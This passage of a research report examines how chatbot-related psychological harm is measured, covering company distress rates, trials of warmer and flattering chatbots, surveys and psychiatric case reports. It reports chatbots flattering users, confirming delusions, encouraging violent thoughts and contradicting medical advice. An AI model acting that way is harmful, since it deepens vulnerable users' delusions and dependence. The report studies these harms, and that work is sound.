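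The first two steps are a long way off. OpenAI looks for signs of mental health emergencies in its users' conversations, while Anthropic has measured whether conversations with Claude could undermine people's ability to think and act for themselves. Because the companies measure different things, nobody can add their figures together or use them to say which company has the worse record. Both sets of figures come from private logs, and without a common definition each company would set its own baseline. A company could lower its rate by defining distress more narrowly, and better detection would look like a sudden rise in harm.

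Even with perfect data, a reporting rule triggered only by change would miss a rate that is high but steady. Suppose an app has 10 million weekly users, 0.5 percent of whom show signs of dependence, and must report any rise in that share of more than a fifth over the average of the previous three months. If the share stayed at 0.5 percent, the app would have nothing to report under this rule, even though 50,000 users showed signs of dependence each week.

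- If the rate stays at 0.5 percent, 50,000 people are affected every week and the company reports nothing.
- If the app grows to 20 million users at the same rate, the number doubles to 100,000 and the company still reports nothing.
- If the rate grows by 2 percent a month, it ends the year about 27 percent higher but is never more than about 4 percent above the recent average.

A rule for sustained increases would catch the slow rise. A fixed limit could catch the steady rate, but only if someone decides how much dependence is acceptable. A limit of 1 percent would never trigger a report here, and one of 0.3 percent would trigger a report every week. Banks can tolerate a steady level of fraud partly because they can measure the loss in money and often refund the customer. A chatbot company bears little of the harm when its users become isolated, so there is less reason to accept its present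 rate as normal.

One solution is for companies to publish the rate every quarter, whatever its level, and for regulators to investigate when it changes. The steady 50,000 would then at least be public.

### The case for narrow triggers

The Commission defends its narrow reading of the AI Act by arguing that the word "serious" filters out reports that require no action. Mengesha and colleagues' estimate of 4 million bad conversations in 2025 supports this argument. If each had produced a report, regulators would have received almost 11,000 a day. At half an hour per report, they would have needed nearly 700 people working every day of the year, and the few urgent reports would have been hard to find.

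Broad triggers could also make companies less candid. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on nine safety-critical American industries and distinguishes two purposes of reporting: learning from failures and holding companies responsible for them. Few systems achieve both, because people who fear a fine are less willing to volunteer information. American aviation has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers. By analogy, a law could require reports of deaths and hospital treatment and leave milder harm to a voluntary channel with some protection from penalties.

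Privacy is another reason to limit mandatory reporting. To report that a user has become dependent, a company has to look for signs of dependence in private conversations. Some users would rather accept a small risk of unrecorded harm than have software regularly assess their state of mind. But if companies must report only the harm they become aware of, a company that never looks for harm will have less to report.

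Reporting is only one legal tool. SB 243 allows people injured by a violation to sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) bans AI systems intended to make fake nude images, as well as systems that foreseeably produce them and lack adequate safeguards. It cites "potentially serious lasting psychological and other harms" to victims, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026. In the United States, the Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. Either of these last two laws probably helps a pupil more than an entry in a government database does.

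Lawsuits and bans work less well for diffuse harm, such as a million people each becoming slightly lonelier. A lawsuit needs a claimant who knows what happened and has lost enough to make suing worthwhile, and a ban needs a practice that legislators can define.

The objections about workload and candour apply mainly to reports of individual cases. If each large company reported a yearly rate, a regulator could read them all in an afternoon, and no one would have to admit fault in a particular case. The privacy objection is harder to answer, although SB 243 already requires operators to detect suicidal users and allows them to report only totals.

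## Estimating distress from chatbot conversation logs

Chatbot companies can look for distress without waiting for anyone to report it, because they hold their users' conversations. Counting cases in these logs avoids most of the six filters that keep private harm out of incident databases. But the results depend on what a company chooses to look for and how well software can recognise it in text.

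### Turning conversations into a rate

The method has four steps:

1. Define the signs. Staff write down what counts as a sign of mania, for example, ideally with advice from clinicians.
2. Run a classifier. This is software, now often a language model, that reads conversations and flags the ones that contain the signs.
3. Check a sample. Clinicians or trained staff read some of the conversations and compare their judgement with the classifier's.
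4. Report a rate. The company divides the number of flagged users, conversations or messages by the total.

How researchers define distress can affect an estimate more than any later step. Epocrates, a reference service for doctors, describes an analysis of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations in which the share about mental health depended almost entirely on how the researchers defined that category. The share was 0.21 percent when they counted only identifiable real people seeking help for a psychological problem. That definition sensibly excludes novelists and psychology students, but it probably also excludes people who are in trouble and haven't asked for help.

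Researchers also have to decide how sure the classifier must be before they count a sign as present. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score messages from 0 to 10 on each of 28 signs. A score of 7 was enough for most signs, but those concerning harm, such as suicidal thoughts, required a 9 to limit false alarms. A higher cut-off also makes the classifier miss more real cases.

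People can check only a small fraction of the results. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using AI judges to review millions of conversations for faults in the model's behaviour, including faults that users did not seem to notice. In those cases, there is no user complaint to compare with the judge's assessment.

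### OpenAI's three rates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives separate estimates for three kinds of sign. The last column below converts them into numbers of people, using the roughly 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
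| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The two suicide figures use different definitions. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

Later papers sometimes merge OpenAI's categories. Gomez and colleagues give 0.07 percent as the rate for "psychosis, mania, or suicidal ideation", although OpenAI's rate for suicidal planning alone is twice as high. Adding the three rates would also be wrong, because some users show more than one sign. The share of users with at least one sign is between 0.15 percent, if the groups overlap as much as possible, and 0.37 percent, if they don't overlap at all.

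Converting a weekly rate into a yearly one also requires knowing how long the signs last. If the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the yearly rate would equal the weekly rate of 0.07 percent, reflecting long illnesses in a few people. If different people showed signs each week, the yearly rate would be about 3.6 percent, reflecting brief crises in many.

More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with this work by writing ideal replies, giving advice and rating the model's answers. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 replies to people in serious difficulty, and agreed 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether a reply was desirable. OpenAI calls this agreement "fair", and some of it will be due to chance.

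The clinicians' agreement concerns ChatGPT's replies, not its users' state of mind. OpenAI's post doesn't report how often a clinician who read a flagged conversation agreed that the user seemed psychotic or manic, which readers would need to know to judge the 0.07 percent figure.

The rates also don't measure how much distress ChatGPT causes, because any service with hundreds of millions of users will have some who are psychotic or suicidal. Comparing rates over time would help, but OpenAI was late to start looking for distress. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, while some users were developing delusions, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for self-harm or distress. OpenAI also warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with these.

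In May 2026 OpenAI described further work on risk that becomes clear only over time, from signals spread across many messages. This could help with harm that builds up slowly, but so far it covers only self-harm and harm to others, not, for example, a user gradually giving up his friends for a chatbot. OpenAI has since released its first report on teenagers' use. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers both the report and the safeguard failure.

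### False alarms when a condition is rare

OpenAI compares its task to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A classifier's sensitivity is the share of affected users it flags, and its specificity is the share of unaffected users it does not flag. OpenAI's post includes neither, so the accuracy figures below are hypothetical.

Suppose that 0.07 percent of users are truly affected, and that the classifier has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99.9 percent. Among a million users:

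- 700 are affected, and the classifier flags 630 of them and misses 70.
- 999,300 are unaffected, and the classifier wrongly flags about 999 of them.

The classifier flags about 1,629 people in all, and only 39 percent of these flags are right. The flagged rate is 0.16 percent, more than double the true rate. In general,

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

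When a condition is this rare, false positives (the second half of the formula) can easily outnumber true positives (the first half). The next table keeps the true rate and sensitivity fixed and changes only the specificity.

| Hypothetical specificity | Correct flags per million users | False alarms per million users | Share of flags that are right | Flagged rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 630 | 9,993 | 6% | 1.06% |
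| 99.9% | 630 | 999 | 39% | 0.16% |
| 99.99% | 630 | 100 | 86% | 0.07% |

If OpenAI's 0.07 percent is the raw share of users that its classifier flagged, the classifier's specificity must be at least 99.93 percent. Otherwise, false alarms alone would exceed the reported rate. This limit doesn't apply if OpenAI corrected the figure for classifier errors.

Changes in the flagged rate over time are also hard to interpret. If the true rate in the first example doubled to 0.14 percent, the flagged rate would rise by only 39 percent, because the number of false alarms would barely change. If engineers raised the specificity from 99.9 to 99.95 percent, the flagged rate would fall by 31 percent even if users were just as distressed as before. This is a serious problem for proposals to have companies report jumps in a rate, unless the companies keep the classifier fixed or run the old and new versions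 side by side.

Checking a sample of flagged cases lets the company correct for false alarms. If clinicians read 1,000 flagged cases and find that 390 were flagged correctly, the company can scale its total down accordingly. Finding the missed cases takes much more reading. The example has 70 of them among some 998,000 unflagged users, so a clinician would have to read the conversations of about 14,000 people, on average, to find one. Reading mainly the cases that scored just below the cut-off would be quicker, but it would not find people who show no sign of distress in what they write.

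A flag can also correctly identify distressed language when the user is not distressed. For example, someone typing a suicidal character's lines for a play may use the same words as someone in danger.

### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Anthropic has studied a different kind of harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

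A chat log seldom reveals what someone's values are or what they did next. The researchers therefore mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, which they rated as none, mild, moderate or severe:

- **Reality distortion potential** is severe if Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information.
- **Value judgement distortion potential** is severe if the user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude.
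- **Action distortion potential** is severe if the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life.

They also rated four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely: treating Claude as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence and vulnerability. The dependence ratings are closest to the companion-chatbot user's case. Moderate dependence includes distress when Claude is unavailable, and severe dependence means the user cannot get through the day without it.

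To protect privacy, language models read the conversations. A small model discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and a larger model rated the rest. In tests, the small model kept almost 90 percent of the relevant conversations. The larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time. This is a lenient measure, because on a four-level scale a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level for every conversation that people hadn't rated severe.

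Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for reality distortion in 0.076 percent of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 1,140. Severe potential for each of the other two kinds was rarer but still appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 contained signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

This 0.076 percent is close to OpenAI's 0.07 percent only by coincidence. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which Claude behaved in a risky way, while OpenAI counted users who might be ill.

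The rates varied widely by topic. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 percent of those about software development, which made up about 40 percent of use. An overall average therefore depends heavily on what people use a chatbot for. A company could lower its average by attracting more programmers, even if it did nothing for users who ask about relationships.

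Some conversations contained evidence that harm had followed. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users acted on a false belief, for instance by ending a relationship. In 0.018 percent, users showed signs of having acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message that Claude had drafted and regretting it. The true figures are probably higher, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

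The evidence on trends comes from a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. Moderate or severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the increase.

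Even so, Claude may not have become more harmful. Users may have become more willing to confide in it, and the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed, since a better model gives users fewer plain errors to complain about. Gomez and colleagues report the rate of severe cases and the upward trend as if both were based on the same 1.5 million conversations, but the trend includes moderate cases and comes only from users who chose to leave a rating.

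Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential, and to those in which they had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings fell below average only for conversations with signs of distorted actions or value judgements, where users often expressed regret. User satisfaction is therefore a poor proxy for harm, at least when the harm is a false belief that the person still holds.

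The method's main weakness for detecting slow harm is that Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately. A user who talks to Claude for ten minutes one month and six hours a day the next could appear in the data as dozens of unremarkable conversations.

### A self-harm estimate for all chatbots

Each company's figures cover only its own products. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate a trend across all chatbots in the United States. They begin with a "monitoring question" that specifies who or what is at risk, what creates the opportunity for harm, which event counts as harm, and over what period. Here, the question is in how many conversations per year an American user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them.

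No single source contains the answer, so the researchers combined several:

1. Take ChatGPT's weekly users, which rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, and fill in the missing months.
2. Keep the 18 percent who are American, and scale up for other chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic. This gives 34 million weekly users at the start and 243 million at the end.
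3. Assume that 0.15 percent of them have a relevant conversation each week, which is OpenAI's rate for suicidal planning or intent.
4. Multiply by the share of bad replies, based on OpenAI's tests: 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October.

These steps produce the rise from 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and from 2.4 million bad replies to 4 million, which together imply the fall from 60 to 33 percent. The calculation relies on a long list of assumptions:

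- OpenAI's 0.15 percent, published in October 2025, also held throughout 2024.
- It holds for Americans and for users of other chatbots.
- Each of these users has one relevant conversation a week.
- Web traffic is a fair guide to the number of users, although many people use apps.
- Other companies' chatbots reply as well or as badly as ChatGPT, and improved at the same time.
- Everyone used ChatGPT's default model, and the versions before GPT-4o, for which there were no data, were equally likely to reply badly.
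- Chatbots do as badly in ordinary conversations as in OpenAI's tests.

The last assumption is the weakest. OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, and it says the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The totals of 2.4 and 4 million could therefore be far too high.

The trend is more robust than the totals. If bad replies were ten times rarer in real conversations than in the tests, the totals would shrink to 240,000 and 400,000, but the share would still fall by nearly half. The trend depends more on the assumption about other companies. If a third of the relevant conversations in 2025 took place on chatbots whose share stayed at 60 percent, the overall share would still fall, but only to about 42 percent.

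Yearly totals also don't show changes within 2025. Under the same assumptions, there were roughly 130,000 bad replies in January 2024 and about the same number in December 2025, although relevant conversations had become seven times as common. The 2025 total is high because of the months before OpenAI updated its model. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a single period.

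They label a trend "mitigating" when more people are exposed but the harm per exposure is falling, and "escalating" when the harm per exposure is rising and exposure isn't falling. They assumed that each harm total could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure total by a factor of 1.5, and simulated many possible values. The resulting probabilities were 59 percent for "mitigating", 10 percent for "escalating" and 32 percent for "unclassifiable". So the improvement is likely but far from certain, even if the assumed error margins are right. The simulation treats errors in the two years as unrelated, but some errors, such as a mistake in the 0.15 percent, would affect both years equally and cancel out. Others, such as an error in the assumption about rival chatbots, could exceed the assumed margins.

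Even a perfect version of this estimate would measure how often chatbots reply badly, not how much users suffer. A user may ignore a terrible reply or die after receiving a good one. If a company trained its chatbot to always give a crisis line number, the count of bad replies would drop at once, whether or not anyone called or felt better. The estimate is useful for judging how chatbots behave, but finding out what happened to users requires trials, surveys or clinical records.

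### Who holds the data and what outsiders can check

Outsiders can't recalculate any of the companies' rates because they can't see the conversations. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers are often the only ones who can see early signs of a problem and have the least incentive to report them. A company that publishes an alarming figure may also attract lawsuits and headlines that a silent competitor avoids. Mengesha and colleagues report that, as of May 2026, Google had released no figure for suicidal conversations with Gemini, although it claims over 750 million active users. Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health* blames much of the gap in knowledge on the companies' "intentional opacity". Privacy also contributes to the gap, since these conversations are some of the most personal records people produce.

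Researchers can ask users for their chat logs instead of relying on companies to provide them. Moore and colleagues collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them through a support group. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5 percent of the users' messages, and flattery or excessive agreement appeared in more than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. Agreement between the researchers and the classifier used to label messages had a kappa of 0.57, close to the 0.61 among the researchers themselves.

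These logs show in detail how a delusion can develop over thousands of messages, which a company's weekly rate can't show. They can't be used to estimate how common such cases are, because the researchers recruited people who had been harmed and left out logs without signs of delusion. The researchers also didn't compare the logs with those of ordinary users, so flattery might be just as frequent in conversations that cause no harm.

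Even one log can be informative. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied all the chats of a man named Brooks. Brooks had no history of mental illness but spent about three weeks in a paranoid spiral with ChatGPT, and got out of it with help from Gemini. An outsider could examine this case only because Brooks survived it, recognised what had happened and kept the record.

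Companies can also give selected outsiders limited access. In August 2026 Transluce, an independent evaluator, released a dataset describing how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health, using anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic. It also published a template of its legal agreements with the companies so that readers can see the terms. This is better than relying on a company's word alone, but the companies still decided whether to take part. A description of mental health conversations is also unlikely to be enough to check the 0.07 percent figure. An independent evaluator would need a random sample of all users, including those the classifier did not flag.

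Companies can share methods more easily than conversations. Sharma and colleagues published their prompts and rating scales, and Moore and colleagues released their classifier, so another company could run either on its own logs. If a regulator required every large company to use the same published classifier, the distress rates they reported would at least measure the same thing. Auditors bound by confidentiality could then read a small random sample of conversations from each company to estimate the classifier's errors. Asking users for consent first would protect their privacy, but it would bias the sample towards people with less sensitive conversations.

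## Measuring psychological effects on users with trials, surveys and clinical records

Chat logs show what users typed, but not how they felt a month later. To find that out, researchers can randomly assign people to different chatbots, survey users, or search medical records.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign participants to different chatbots. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average, so a later difference between them probably comes from the chatbot. Researchers can therefore estimate how users would have fared with a different chatbot, which they can't do from logs or incident reports.

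In 2025 Fang and colleagues, a team from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, which made nine groups. Questionnaires covered four outcomes:

- loneliness, with eight statements from the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire;
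- contact with family and friends, with the six-question Lubben scale;
- emotional dependence, with a scale adapted from one about dependence on other people;
- problematic use, with questions about addiction-like use of ChatGPT.

By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. The study cannot show whether ChatGPT caused either change, because all nine groups used it.

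The conditions people were randomly assigned to made little difference. Those assigned personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those assigned open-ended ones, but tended to be less emotionally dependent. Voice users at first seemed less lonely and dependent than text users, though this advantage shrank among heavy users.

The finding that attracted most attention was that participants who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, whichever group they were in. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so a bad month could have caused both the heavier use and the loneliness. Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's starting scores, which reduces this problem but does not account for troubles that began after the first questionnaire.

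Participants averaged about five minutes a day, and nobody averaged more than 28, so the trial provides very little evidence about people who talk to a companion app for hours every evening.

### Trials of warmer and more flattering chatbots

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how warm and relationship-seeking a chatbot was. They found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to this behaviour, then added or subtracted it to make five versions, from coldest to warmest. A representative sample of 2,028 British adults talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to discuss either emotional topics or British politics.

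The warmer versions made people more attached. Sadness when conversations ended and the intention to seek AI companionship in future were both 6 points higher on a 100-point scale than with the colder versions. Participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth.

Kirk and colleagues worried most about people who came to like the chatbot less while wanting it more, a pattern also seen in addiction. About 23 percent of participants fitted this profile. The researchers estimate that one extra person would develop it for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 if the conversations were also emotional. This is the closest any of these trials comes to measuring slow dependence, but the profile isn't a diagnosis. The study measured "wanting" as sadness at parting. That sadness rose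 mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so some of it may have been what people ordinarily feel when saying goodbye.

Warmth did not detectably affect emotional health (a combined score for depression, anxiety and general wellbeing), but the topic of conversation did. People who discussed emotional matters scored 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who discussed politics. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread.) Compared with people who had talked to the chatbot only once, the emotional group did about as well and the politics group did better. The emotional conversations may therefore have failed to help rather than done harm, though Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people between the one-session study and the four-week one.

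Researchers can vary a chatbot's flattery more easily than its warmth. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions straight after one conversation, so we don't know whether people went on to apologise less. If they did, part of the harm fell on the other person in the conflict, who never used the chatbot.

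Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tested the effects of chatbot flattery over three weeks. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. The chatbot users had 12 conversations about decisions that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship. The flattered group rated its satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The two groups did not differ in time spent with other people or in emotional wellbeing.

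That is a loss of 0.2 standard deviations, which is fairly large for three weeks of chatting, but people who score 5.51 out of 7 are still mostly satisfied. Satisfaction was also an exploratory measure, so the result needs repeating. The study did not follow participants after the three weeks, although Ibrahim and colleagues describe the effects as lasting.

A trial's conclusions can depend on what it compares the chatbot with. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games every day for 21 days. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on their social health or relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that a follow-up four weeks later found the word games had been more habit-forming than Replika. Without the word-game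 group, researchers might have taken any continued use of Replika as a sign that it was addictive.

### Evidence of benefit

Some studies find that chatbots can reduce loneliness. In experiments, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In their week-long study, an AI companion reduced loneliness consistently, and the effect depended largely on whether users felt heard. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* reports on a randomised study of 120 severely lonely students in which one group regularly used Replika for emotional and academic support.

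*The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* describes preliminary evidence from evaluations suggesting that Woebot and Wysa, two chatbots built for mental health care, may reduce symptoms of depression and anxiety. Both offer structured exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, so good results for them are weak evidence about companion apps or ChatGPT.

The longer trials of general-purpose chatbots are less encouraging. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 British adults. Three quarters of those who talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes followed its advice, but their wellbeing did not improve. Kirk and colleagues found that warm chatbots left people's mood about 2.5 points out of 100 higher after each conversation than cold ones did, but this gain shrank over the month.

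Much of the disagreement comes from differences in when researchers questioned participants. Researchers who ask right after a conversation measure immediate relief, while those who ask at the end of a month measure how much of it remains. The participants also differed, since severely lonely students have much more room to improve than a representative sample of adults, most of whom were probably not very lonely to begin with. A chatbot could therefore help lonely people and do nothing for the average user, and a trial that reports only the average would miss the benefit, just as it could miss a harm.

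### Why a small average effect can matter

An effect of 0.05 standard deviations is too small for almost anyone to notice in themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small effects can still add up across hundreds of millions of users, which is arithmetically correct under certain conditions.

Suppose that scores on a distress questionnaire follow a normal distribution, and that a score at least two standard deviations above the average indicates serious distress. About 2.28 percent of people score that high. If everyone's score rises by 0.05 standard deviations, the share becomes 2.56 percent. Among 100 million users, that is about 280,000 more people in serious distress.

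This calculation assumes that:

- the scores really follow a bell curve, even at the extremes;
- the chatbot caused the shift, and the shift lasts;
- the 100 million users resemble the people in the trial;
- everyone shifts by the same amount.

The first assumption is doubtful for many distress scales because most healthy people score near zero, which makes the curve lopsided. The last assumption matters even more. The table keeps the average shift at 0.05 but spreads it differently.

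| Who is affected | Share above the cut-off | Extra people per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, by 0.05 standard deviations | 2.56% | About 280,000 |
| One person in ten, by 0.5 | 2.72% | About 440,000 |
| One person in twenty, by 1 | 2.95% | About 680,000 |
| Only people with below-average distress, by 0.1 | 2.28% | None |

The second and third rows are based on the assumption that people are affected at random. If people who are already distressed are more sensitive to chatbots, the number would be even higher. A trial should therefore report both the average and how many people got much worse.

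Trials have trouble finding such small shifts at all. A shift of 0.05 standard deviations is as hard to detect as the 0.1-point change in life satisfaction that called for about 6,300 people per group. Researchers can reduce this number by adjusting for starting scores. If the starting and final scores have a correlation of *r*, the required number shrinks to

6,300 × (1 − *r*²).

Even with a correlation of 0.8, that is about 2,300 people per group, more than twice as many as Kirk and colleagues had on each side of their comparisons.

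The estimated effect of warmth on emotional health was zero, with a 95 percent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from −0.05 to +0.05. The trial is good evidence against a large average effect over four weeks, but it can't rule out the shift in the example above or an equally large benefit.

### Dropout, missing users and borrowed scales

In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, 89 percent of participants finished. In the flattery trial, 84 percent of the chatbot users completed all 12 sessions, and 90 percent of the group without a chatbot completed both surveys. These are good figures for online studies, but the people who leave may be the ones who were harmed. Suppose that a chatbot has no effect on the 89 percent who finish and makes the other 11 percent worse by half a standard deviation. The true average harm is then about 0.055 standard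 deviations, slightly more than in the example above, but the data from those who finished would show no effect. Ibrahim and colleagues found that dropout rates did not differ significantly between conditions. This is reassuring but doesn't rule out the problem, since the same number of people can leave each condition for different reasons.

Other people never join a trial. Someone developing paranoid beliefs is unlikely to sign up for a university study, and researchers have an ethical duty to avoid harming vulnerable people. Cheng and colleagues chose fairly low-stakes conflicts to limit participants' distress. This is the right way to run an experiment, but it means trials provide the least evidence about the people at greatest risk.

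Even a trial that included them would probably be too small. If none of 1,000 chatbot users develops psychosis, the true rate could still, by a standard rule of thumb, be as high as 0.3 percent, or 300,000 people in 100 million.

Three or four weeks is also short for a harm that develops over months. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people as harms that can occur even when a chatbot writes nothing obviously unsafe. It argues for judging chatbots by how users change over time. But by the time a long trial ends, companies have usually replaced the model. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments between January and April 2026 on a version of GPT-4o from November 2024.

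The questionnaires also have problems, because psychologists designed many of them before companion chatbots existed. The eight-item UCLA loneliness scale includes the statement "I can find companionship when I want it". A user who has stopped seeing his friends could truthfully agree because he has the app, and his loneliness score would improve. Whether he is really less lonely is partly a philosophical question, which the scale was not designed to answer.

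Screening questions for depression and anxiety are good at finding people who may need treatment, but less good at detecting humiliation or a user's growing doubt about their own judgement. Trials can add questions about chatbots, as Kirk and colleagues did when they asked about sadness at parting, but a new question has no clinical cut-off and no earlier results to compare with.

### What surveys can add

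Surveys reach people that trials miss, and can show how many people are exposed. Kirk and colleagues surveyed British adults before their trial and found that 33 percent had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Eight percent did so weekly and 4 percent daily. Most of these users had used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, not companion apps, so laws that cover only companion apps could miss much of this use.

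Other surveys give very different figures because they ask different questions. Ibrahim and colleagues cite figures showing that 12 percent of American teenagers and over 20 percent of young adults turn to chatbots for personal support. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which 30 percent of teenagers talked to AI instead of people for "serious conversations". *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* reports estimates that roughly 25 to 50 percent of people use chatbots for mental health, but it combines surveys of the general population with surveys of people who already use chatbots, and the latter naturally find more use.

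These figures all measure exposure, which is easier to ask about than harm. Chandra and colleagues surveyed only people who had already had a bad experience. A representative survey could also include people who hadn't, but if serious harm is rare, careless answers could outnumber real cases, as false alarms can with a classifier. Respondents would also have to notice the harm and judge its cause, as people who file reports do. Asking about specific changes, such as lost sleep or cancelled plans, would probably work better than asking about "harm".

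Researchers can instead measure chatbot use and mental health separately and test whether they are correlated. Ibrahim and colleagues note that recent surveys link frequent personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression, but that the direction of causation is unclear. Depressed people may have more reason to talk to a chatbot. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, studied use and loneliness in 404 regular users of companion chatbots. A survey that includes only regular users can compare different kinds of users, but it can't compare them with non-users.

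Surveying the same people over time helps show what came first. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion platform Character.AI twice, about 12 months apart. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and later to use them more for companionship and confide in them more. Those who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people in person and had lower wellbeing.

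This is the best evidence here on companion-chatbot users who gradually drop their friends, and it covers a year instead of a month. It is still weaker than it looks, partly because the links are small. In the model, a rise of one standard deviation in the intensity of chatbot use goes with a fall of 0.17 standard deviations in time spent with people. A rise of one standard deviation in that time goes with a rise of about 0.14 in wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives a loss in wellbeing of about 0.02 standard deviations by this route. The intensity of chatbot use at the first survey had no significant direct link with wellbeing a year later, once the model accounted for earlier wellbeing and current use.

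The key measurements of chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing also all came from the second survey, so a user who lost his friends first and then turned to the app would produce the same pattern. The wellbeing scale covers social as well as psychological wellbeing, so someone who sees fewer people may score lower partly by definition. 63 percent of the original participants did not return. Some may have recovered and lost interest, while others may have been too unwell to answer, which would bias the result in opposite directions.

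### Case reports and psychiatric records

Clinicians see the severe cases that trials and surveys miss. A case report describes one patient in detail and sometimes quotes the conversations. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. A chatbot had appeared to confirm his delusions and had contradicted medical advice, but the doctors attributed the episode to substance use.

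In another case, the order of events is unclear. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that coded messages online were guiding him on a mission. Doctors diagnosed psychosis and prescribed medication, but after six weeks he had improved little. He had gone from a few hours of gaming and social media to spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. The chatbot may have sustained his delusions, his illness may have led him to use it more, or both.

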